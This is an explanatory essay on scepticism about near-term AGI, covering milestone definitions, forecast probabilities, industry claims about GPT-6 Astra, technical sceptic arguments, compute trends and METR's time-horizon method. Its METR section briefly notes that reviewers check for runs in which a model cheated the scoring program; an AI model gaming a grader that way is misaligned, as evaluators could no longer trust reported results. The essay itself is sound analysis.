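# Scepticism about near-term AGI: the evidence for and against, and what a longer timeline does to the argument

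## What it means to say that AGI is near, and three ways to doubt it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. For a long time, few people outside a small research community used the term. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces it to researchers who kept the goal of building thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, one of the field's periodic slumps. Today the argument centres on large language models, which are programs that learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and on the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people at these companies, and some independent forecasters, expect AGI within a few years. Others expect it much later, or from a different kind of system, or not at all.

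The claim that "AGI is right around the corner" combines a milestone, a date and a probability. Without all three, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in every year from now to 2050 and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one means a system that handles most office work and the other means one that outdoes every living expert.

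### The milestone

Forecasters and survey designers have tried to pin the milestone down, and they have ended up with several.

| Milestone | When it counts as met |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than humans |
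| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers. SAR and TED-AI are terms used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a new forecast in November 2026.

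One person can give these milestones very different dates without contradicting herself. Suppose she expects SAR in 2029, because AI research happens on computers and many of its experiments give quick, measurable results. She might put AGI at 2033, since much of law, teaching and management lacks those advantages, and TED-AI a few years later, since it's harder to outperform the best people than to match skilled ones. She might put HLMI at 2050, because "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, which require cheap robots that can do manual work. The gaps between her dates depend mostly on how much she thinks automated researchers would speed up everything else. If they would speed it all up, the later dates fall soon after 2029. If factories, laboratory experiments and robots limit the pace, the dates are further apart.

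In a 2023 survey, researchers from the same pool gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap shows that even careful wording does not guarantee consistent answers.

Two other distinctions help explain how definitions of AGI differ. One is between generality and level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares about generality, and on that basis he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. The other distinction is between cognition as a whole and paid work. Togelius (2025) offered an "economic definition", which requires an AI's work to compete in quality with an average human professional's.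 He called it the most defensible version he could think of, but acknowledged that it omits physical manipulation, things nobody has worked out how to monetise, and things that do not divide neatly into tasks.

### The date and the probability

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might be reached. Forecasters usually state it as a cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone will have been reached by the end of a given year. In symbols, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date of arrival. F never falls as t grows, because a milestone reached by 2034 has also been reached by 2060.

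In December 2026, a forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 85% by the end of 2060. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability she assigns to the period between those dates.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 2029–2034 | 25% | about 4 points |
| 2035–2060 | 35% | about 1.3 points |
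| After 2060, or never | 15% | no figure |

Her median date, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2034. Her modal date is the single most likely year. Three figures are not enough to determine it, but unless she concentrates her probability on one later year, it is 2027 or 2028, at least six years before the median. The mode comes earlier because the probability she gives to later dates is large in total but spread over many years.

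She can truthfully say that AGI will probably not come in the next two years, since she gives that a 75% chance, and that it will very likely come within decades. She could also tell a journalist that the most likely single year is 2028, though a headline based on that alone would suggest she held a different view. All three statements are consistent with the same forecast. She should not say that AGI is right around the corner, if the phrase means "more likely than not within two or three years", but a one-in-four chance of something this large is enough to justify planning for it.

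The 15% in the last row of the table covers both a late arrival and no arrival at all, and her forecast does not divide it between them. If any of it belongs to "never", her forecast has no finite average arrival date, but it still has a median.

### Claims that it has already happened

Some people think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the press briefing that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he goes a little further ("I think we're there") but leaves readers to decide for themselves. This was Brockman's personal view,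 and OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, as Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

That weekend Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". The same post promoted the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had developed the model, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents for the first.

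Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to place. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, a blog post hostile to the industry, lists him beside Huang as saying that the release opened the age of AGI, but the reports from the briefing give the declaration to Brockman. Altman's other remarks point in several directions:

- In January 2025 he wrote of AGI, "nor have we built it", in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. That same month, as PYMNTS, in *Sam Altman*, reported, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of the five levels by which OpenAI tracked its progress.
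- On the Big Technology Podcast he suggested that AGI might already have come without anyone noticing, and regretted that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central.
- In another interview, which 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, reported in Chinese, he judged AGI very close and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 near the threshold.
- A few days before the Astra release he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", if Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, is right; that page is a machine-written blog post which cites the *Guardian*.

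OpenAI's definition of AGI also varies. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) set beside the Astra announcement in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could meet the first definition but not the second by taking over most paid work while remaining worse than people at many other things.

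The term AGI once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described a clause under which Microsoft would lose some of its access to future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. That trigger had gone by the Astra briefing, as Brockman said when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration. He instead called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI may as well use it as one. Brockman may simply believe what he said, so that conclusion is a little too quick. But when someone who sells the model or the chips declares AGI without an agreed test, the declaration is weak evidence that anyone has met a demanding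 milestone.

OpenAI's demonstrations did cover a broad range of work. Fried lists a formatted legal contract, a circuit-board layout, a draft tax return and an improved result on gaps between prime numbers, but adds that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors. Success on a varied list of tasks does not show that a system can do *nearly all* cognitive work as well as skilled people.

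Others set a much higher standard. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the AGI movement, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, wants a system that learns and reasons better than humans after reading far less than they do. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, which is well above human level.

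### Not soon, not by present methods, not ever

Sceptics of near-term AGI also mean different things, and treating their doubts as stronger or weaker versions of one opinion causes a good deal of confusion.

"Not soon" is a doubt about the date. Someone who says "no AGI before 2032" is wrong if a system meets the stated milestone before then, and right otherwise. A doubt expressed as a probability is harder to test. If AGI arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance was no more mistaken than a meteorologist who gives rain a 25% chance on a day that turns out wet. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events the forecaster rates at 25% happen about a quarter of the time.

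"Not by present methods" is a doubt about the route to AGI. It holds that larger language models with more training will stall short of AGI, and that researchers will need an idea they do not yet have. An AGI built by present methods would refute it. But it is hard to say which methods count as present, because developers keep adding things such as training by trial and reward, access to software tools, and teams of agents. The sceptic has to name the insufficient methods in advance, because otherwise sceptics can call every addition a new method and enthusiasts can call it more of the same. Bach's standard raises a further problem, because it makes a condition on how a system learns part of the milestone. A language model trained on the whole internet could do every job in the economy and still fail his test.

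This doubt doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. AGI could be beyond present methods and still be close, if somebody finds the missing idea next year. A sceptic who concludes "it is decades away" from "language models will not do it" needs a further claim about how long the missing idea will take to find.

The "not ever" view has two versions. One is that no machine could do what human minds do. The other is that people could build AGI but never will, because of law, cost, catastrophe or loss of interest. One working system would refute both versions, but no amount of waiting would confirm either, because AGI might still be built after a century without it. An argument that AGI is impossible has to identify something that brains do and machines cannot, and the failures of current models are not enough to establish that.

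If "not ever" is true, so are the other two doubts, but either of those can be true without it. The forecaster with the 2034 median, for example, gives "not in the next two years" a 75% chance and "not ever" at most 15%.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams drew a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three expectations. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback will greatly speed up progress. The second is that the process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Williams observes that each expectation combines a claim about where AI is going with a claim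 about how fast it will get there and how large the effects will be.

Williams leans towards what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic doubts the superintelligence perspective, partly because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and such claims need unusually strong evidence. But she does not dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, deny abilities that they have or are clearly on track to have, or confidently announce that the technology is about to hit a wall. Most fundamentally, she does not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could replicate.

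He is a sceptic himself, but he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He says responsible sceptics therefore have to allow that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Even the best sceptical arguments give no reason to doubt the direction of change, and show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual.

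Of the three doubts, Williams keeps "not soon" and drops the claim that AGI is impossible. "Not by present methods" fits his scheme less neatly, because a sceptic about language models can accept that AI is heading towards AGI and still doubt that language models will get there. Being right about the direction also counts for less than he suggests. A forecaster who promises AGI for 2027 and sees it arrive in 2070 had the direction right but misled everyone who planned around the date. His point does have force against a sceptic who shows that 2027 is too early and then treats the matter as closed.

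### Who holds which view in late 2026

Huang and Brockman say that AGI is here, and Agüera y Arcas says that generality, at least, has been here for years. People who expect superintelligence soon have a similar outlook, though they usually have a much higher bar in mind. Williams finds many of them in AI safety work and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The best known include Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027.

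Williams counts himself, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who accept that AI is progressing rapidly but doubt the superintelligence perspective. Goertzel and Bach expect machines to surpass humans one day but think today's models lack something essential.

A last group objects to the question of when AGI will arrive. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that she dislikes the term AGI because it is so ill-defined and because it assumes that humans have something like general intelligence, which she doubts. For her, asking for a date is premature until someone defines the term. Monroe regards AGI as a marketing term and expects shortages of energy and materials to end the AI boom.

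## Arguments that present methods will fall short

The main technical arguments for expecting AGI late, or by another route, are that language models do not learn from the work they do, that small errors pile up over long tasks, that the models cope badly with unfamiliar problems, that learning human-like behaviour from data is mathematically intractable, and that the chips, text and money behind recent progress will run short. Such doubts were mainstream as recently as March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a survey from that month in which 76% of researchers thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. All five arguments date from before the autumn of 2026, and some have held up much better than others.

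### Learning on the job

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then freeze. New information from a work session goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost when the session ends. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave this loss as his main reason for expecting AGI later than many of his guests did.

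Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated them five out of ten and was bothered that they did not improve over time. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, but he could teach a model only by writing better instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next student. A model did improve within a session once he had rewritten a paragraph or two for it, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

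He put even odds on AI doing his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices, and on AI learning on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role by 2032. He expected the second ability to matter enormously, because an AI could pool what all its copies learned at work.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave Patel a longer list of faults that October in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to work through, but stressed that they were tractable. He based this estimate on intuition from some fifteen years of watching predictions succeed or fail. Fortune (2025) reported that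 he considered his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

One reply is that a long enough context window would solve the problem. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, the window could hold six months of experience. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that more context and more computing power would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. He therefore saw the lack of it as a product problem, not a bottleneck.

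Patel answered in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, with arithmetic about memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model, has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it has about 0.075 bits of storage per token of training. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. This helps to explain why models use information in their context so well, and also why the approach gets expensive. An hour of video is about a million tokens, which at Llama's rate needs 320 gigabytes, so six months of forty-hour weeks would need more than 300 terabytes. Newer designs compress this memory a good deal. Patel thought that what a model learns on the job must eventually be stored in its weights, and the usual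 methods of training weights need far more examples than one job provides.

He also described a possible solution, in which developers could follow a long session by training the base model to make the same predictions as the copy that has the whole session in its context. This would move the lesson into the weights without storing the transcript. He imagined something like this working by the end of 2027, with an AI that spends a week on a project, gets positive feedback and keeps what it learned.

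Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had earlier disputed the premise in a comment under the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could do the same. He argued that it works worse for now because models judge their own output less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but that these differences were of degree and were shrinking. Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples. Another commenter, who had worked on *AI 2027*, similarly argued that automated research would speed everything up, so an ability that seemed due in 2032 might arrive in 2028.

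Patel now agrees with them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted in November that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this would take most of a decade. AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models do best, because a researcher can measure whether a new training recipe works without a theory of why.

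He has kept his premise, though. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still described current models as worse than humans at almost everything, and wrote that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He no longer thinks humans have to supply the missing ability. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning fuzzy goals into measurements that a model cannot game. Patel pointed to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These answer her objection only in part, since a model could do well on both and still be a poor colleague.

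Karpathy has also changed his mind, on the narrower question of whether agents work. In October 2025 he said that they "just don't work". By December he was leaving 80% of his coding to them, up from 20% in November, and he thought they had crossed a threshold of coherence, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In March he let an agent experiment on the training code of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, Fortune (2026) reported. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up this kind of research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He gave no new date for AGI with any of this, so a decade remains his last stated estimate, though he has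 since changed his mind about some of the reasons for it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still makes the argument in full. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his estimate that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. But Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with ideas he and Javed already have. Someone who believes this has little reason to expect the other three quarters to take decades.

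### Compounding error

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has an argument that fits in one line of algebra. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

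P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that models that predict the next word were doomed without a major redesign because their errors compound. With an error rate of 1% per step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps without an error, and about 0.004% get through 1,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the share that get through 1,000 steps to only about 37%. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on "world models" that learn to predict how a situation will change rather than which word comes next.

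The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Changing either assumption gives very different results, even if new errors still occur at an average rate of 1% per step.

| Assumption about errors | Success after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 37% | 0.004% |
| One task in ten has a 10% error rate per step, the rest have none | 90% | 90% |
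| The model repairs nine errors in ten immediately | 90% | 37% |
| Once off course, the model has a 20% chance per step of getting back | 95% | 95% |

In the second row, errors cluster in tasks that the model cannot do, and length hardly matters for the others. In the third row, fixing most errors immediately only delays the decline and does not change its shape. In the fourth row, an error can be repaired ten or fifty steps later, so only the errors still present at the end count. The success rate therefore levels off at r/(e + r), where r is the chance of recovery per step. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is about 95% at any length.

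How well a model recovers from errors depends on the task. A programmer's tests keep failing until somebody fixes the bug, and a proof checker rejects a bad step however late it comes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced in November 2026 is 17 million lines long, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. At one unrepaired error per million lines, the chance of completing a proof that long without an error would have been about four in a hundred million. Even in June 2025, Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast described models that changed course when their reasoning led nowhere. Task time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, have also grown steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed rate of fatal error.

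LeCun's formula fits better where nothing signals a mistake, such as an early misreading of what a contract is for, or where a mistake can't be undone, such as a misjudged email to a client. In January 2026, The Decoder reported, Karpathy still found that coding agents, among other faults, made wrong assumptions and kept building on them without checking. Whether such an error ruins the work depends on whether someone checks it, and an employer who has to check everything saves less labour than the success rate suggests.

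### Problems unlike the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on problems that do not. This is hard to test on a language model because its training data covers a large share of everything people have written. A model may do well on an exam because it can reason or because it trained on many similar exams, and observers cannot tell which from the score alone. Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which handle explicit rules and variables.

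François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, built a test to distinguish intelligence from practised skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this definition, a high score at a practised task is weak evidence of intelligence. His ARC-AGI puzzles each show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new case. Ordinary people can solve most of them without training. Chollet has also argued, in a remark Voss dates to 2024, that the industry's fixation on language models set AGI back by five to ten years. He was estimating the delay, not predicting when AGI will arrive.

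For several years the ARC puzzles were the sceptics' best evidence. Language models did badly on the first version until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% at great expense. A harder second version followed in 2025, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results, released on 4 December, and that the best reached 91.25%.

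ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so the agent has to explore, guess what counts as winning and plan. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as measuring passive fluid intelligence, and the third as a challenge to adapt on the fly. A model's performance depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes it each new screen and controls what it can keep from earlier turns.

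| System | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapter from the provider | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, December 2026 | Winning competition entry, runs offline | 72.56% |

The first score cost $26,000 to obtain, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading of the gap between the first two rows in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had argued for the other reading in July, before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well once it could retain its past reasoning and compress a long history to fit in the context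 window. With those settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has the stronger argument in this dispute. Neither setting gives hints about the puzzles, and nobody would test a person by erasing her train of thought after every move. Still, the score drops by 37 points when a model has to rely on its own notes, which shows how much these systems depend on an unbroken record of their reasoning. This is close to Patel's complaint in 2025.

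The claim that language models cannot handle new puzzles has not held up, and models are beating the tests faster. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, and the third about six months. Faisal credits the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test, which gives Marcus and Chollet some support, because critics of plain language models had been asking for additions of this kind. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model performs evenly across tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian report, covers both the score and users' complaints about the same model. Chollet would consider AGI to have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and one solved test cannot show that.

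A weaker form of the argument is more plausible. Models can learn nearly anything with enough practice, but they need a huge amount of it. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that they are about a millionth as efficient in training as humans. He thought this explained why progress on computer use had been slow, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming problem, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect the bots and block them. They can build imitation websites instead, at some cost. But they have no imitation of a court case, an election or a new company, where the result takes months or years and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

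The companies are betting that skills from millions of checkable tasks will carry over to work of this kind. The ARC results are mildly encouraging, since the games are new to the player. But the games are also short and easy to replay, and the outcome is known quickly.

### The claimed proof of intractability

Unlike the other sceptics, Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, in which case a machine could do it in principle, but they claim that nobody can create such a machine through machine learning with a feasible amount of time and computing power.

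The proof assumes an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks suitable behaviour more often than chance by a margin that is not vanishingly small. The proof shows that any efficient method for this task would also solve a problem known to be hard. In that problem, the solver is given data and a promise that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program predicts it better than chance, and has to say which is true. An efficient solution would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost no expert believes that such algorithms exist, so the proof concludes that the engineer must fail.

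In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy identifies the gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The second problem is hard because the data can come from any source, including one built to hide its pattern, as a good cipher does, whereas the engineer's data comes from people. To connect the two problems, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour can be as hard to learn from as the worst possible source, but they assume it.

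The proof also does not depend on the data being about humans. If photographs replaced situations and the labels "cat" and "dog" replaced behaviours, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to tell cats from dogs, which machines have done well for over a decade. They can do it because real photographs have regularities of a kind that neural networks tend to find. According to Guerzhoy, any repair would face two obstacles, because a new proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of the learning system in question.

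The results of 2026 matter less here than for the other arguments. A theorem about intractability describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no single success refutes it. Proving the conjecture it rests on would not fix the theorem, because the step from arbitrary data to human data would still be unjustified. Someone may justify that step, but until then the theorem has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

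### Chips, text and money

Tim Dettmers, who is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He argued that discussions of AI overlook the physical limits of chips. A chip must fetch data before computing with it, and fetching gets slower as memory grows. On his account, graphics processors stopped improving much in performance for their price around 2018, and later gains came from one-time improvements, such as using less precise numbers, that were nearly exhausted. Because steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he said, scaling could continue for perhaps one or two more years.

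His definition of AGI includes physical work as well as cognitive work, so it is closer to the survey milestone HLMI than to AGI as most forecasters define it.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist who also works on running models efficiently, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* the same month. He argued that developers were using only a fraction of their chips' computing capacity and that the models then on sale reflected an older generation of hardware, so much further progress could come from hardware they had already bought.

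Later measurements partly support each of them, because growth in AI computing power has slowed a lot but is still very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over four years, the earlier rate would multiply it by about 1,300 and the present rate by 39. If each tenfold increase in computing power produces the same improvement in ability, which is a rough rule at best, that improvement took about 15 months at the old pace and takes about 30 now.

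The slowdown does not confirm Dettmers's explanation. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) attributes most of the recent rise in the world's capacity to run AI agents to newer chips, though Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. This is some evidence against the view that chips have nearly stopped improving. Dettmers could answer that these are the last of the one-off gains, and on his own schedule the next year or so should show whether that is true.

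Cost is a more certain limit. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the cost of a single run would rise from a billion dollars to about $300 billion, or 1% of the American economy, in six and a half years, and nearly sixfold again in the next two. Patel made a similar point in his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The computing power behind leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought that limits on chips, electricity and the size of the economy would all prevent that growth from continuing after 2030. He expected progress to depend mostly on better algorithms from then on, and the yearly chance of reaching AGI to drop sharply.

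Text is running short as well, but so far this has done less harm than many people expected. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and thought developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by choosing text more carefully and having models write more of it. A study that Patel commissioned compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering and synthetic text. But Sutton told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake", because the world is far more complicated than any simulation of it.

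Companies have also shifted effort from predicting text to reinforcement learning, which teaches a model less per hour of computing. A model that learns by prediction gets information from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learning from a task that a machine marks right or wrong may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information. If progress has to rely more on this kind of training just as growth in computing slows, the two problems will make each other worse. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 partly defends the method, arguing that the few bits change only what the model needs to succeed and leave its other knowledge intact.

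### Which doubts the arguments still support

Limits on chips and money are the best technical reason to think AGI is not near. They apply to any method that needs large-scale computing, and sales figures already show part of the slowdown. They do not support the claim in the title of Dettmers's essay that AGI will not happen, because slower growth would delay AGI without ruling it out. They are also a poor reason to be confident that AGI won't arrive in the next three or four years, when computing power will probably still be growing quickly.

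The lack of learning on the job supports "not by this method", if the method is a frozen model that keeps notes. It supports "not soon" only if we also assume that human researchers will have to find the remedy at roughly their usual pace. Patel believed this in 2025 but no longer does. The same reasoning applies to the need for enormous amounts of practice. It is a real weakness of present training, but how long it lasts depends on whether humans or AI systems are working to fix it. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would also support "not by this method" if someone repaired it, but as it stands it supports none of the doubts.

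LeCun's formula no longer holds as a general law about long outputs, and neither does the claim that systems built on language models cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles or Karpathy's verdict that agents don't work. People who still rely on these arguments need a narrower version, about work that nobody can check or practise. None of the five arguments supports the view that AGI will never arrive. Even van Rooij and colleagues, who make the most sweeping claim, accept that human-level AI is possible in principle.

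## What trends in measured ability say about the date

Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. This avoids having to judge which technical obstacles will prove serious, but the trend won't reflect an obstacle that hasn't yet slowed progress. The best-known such trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR plots the length of task that models can complete against the models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought that many people first encountered the case for taking AI seriously through this work.

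### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable timings.

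Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and other tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

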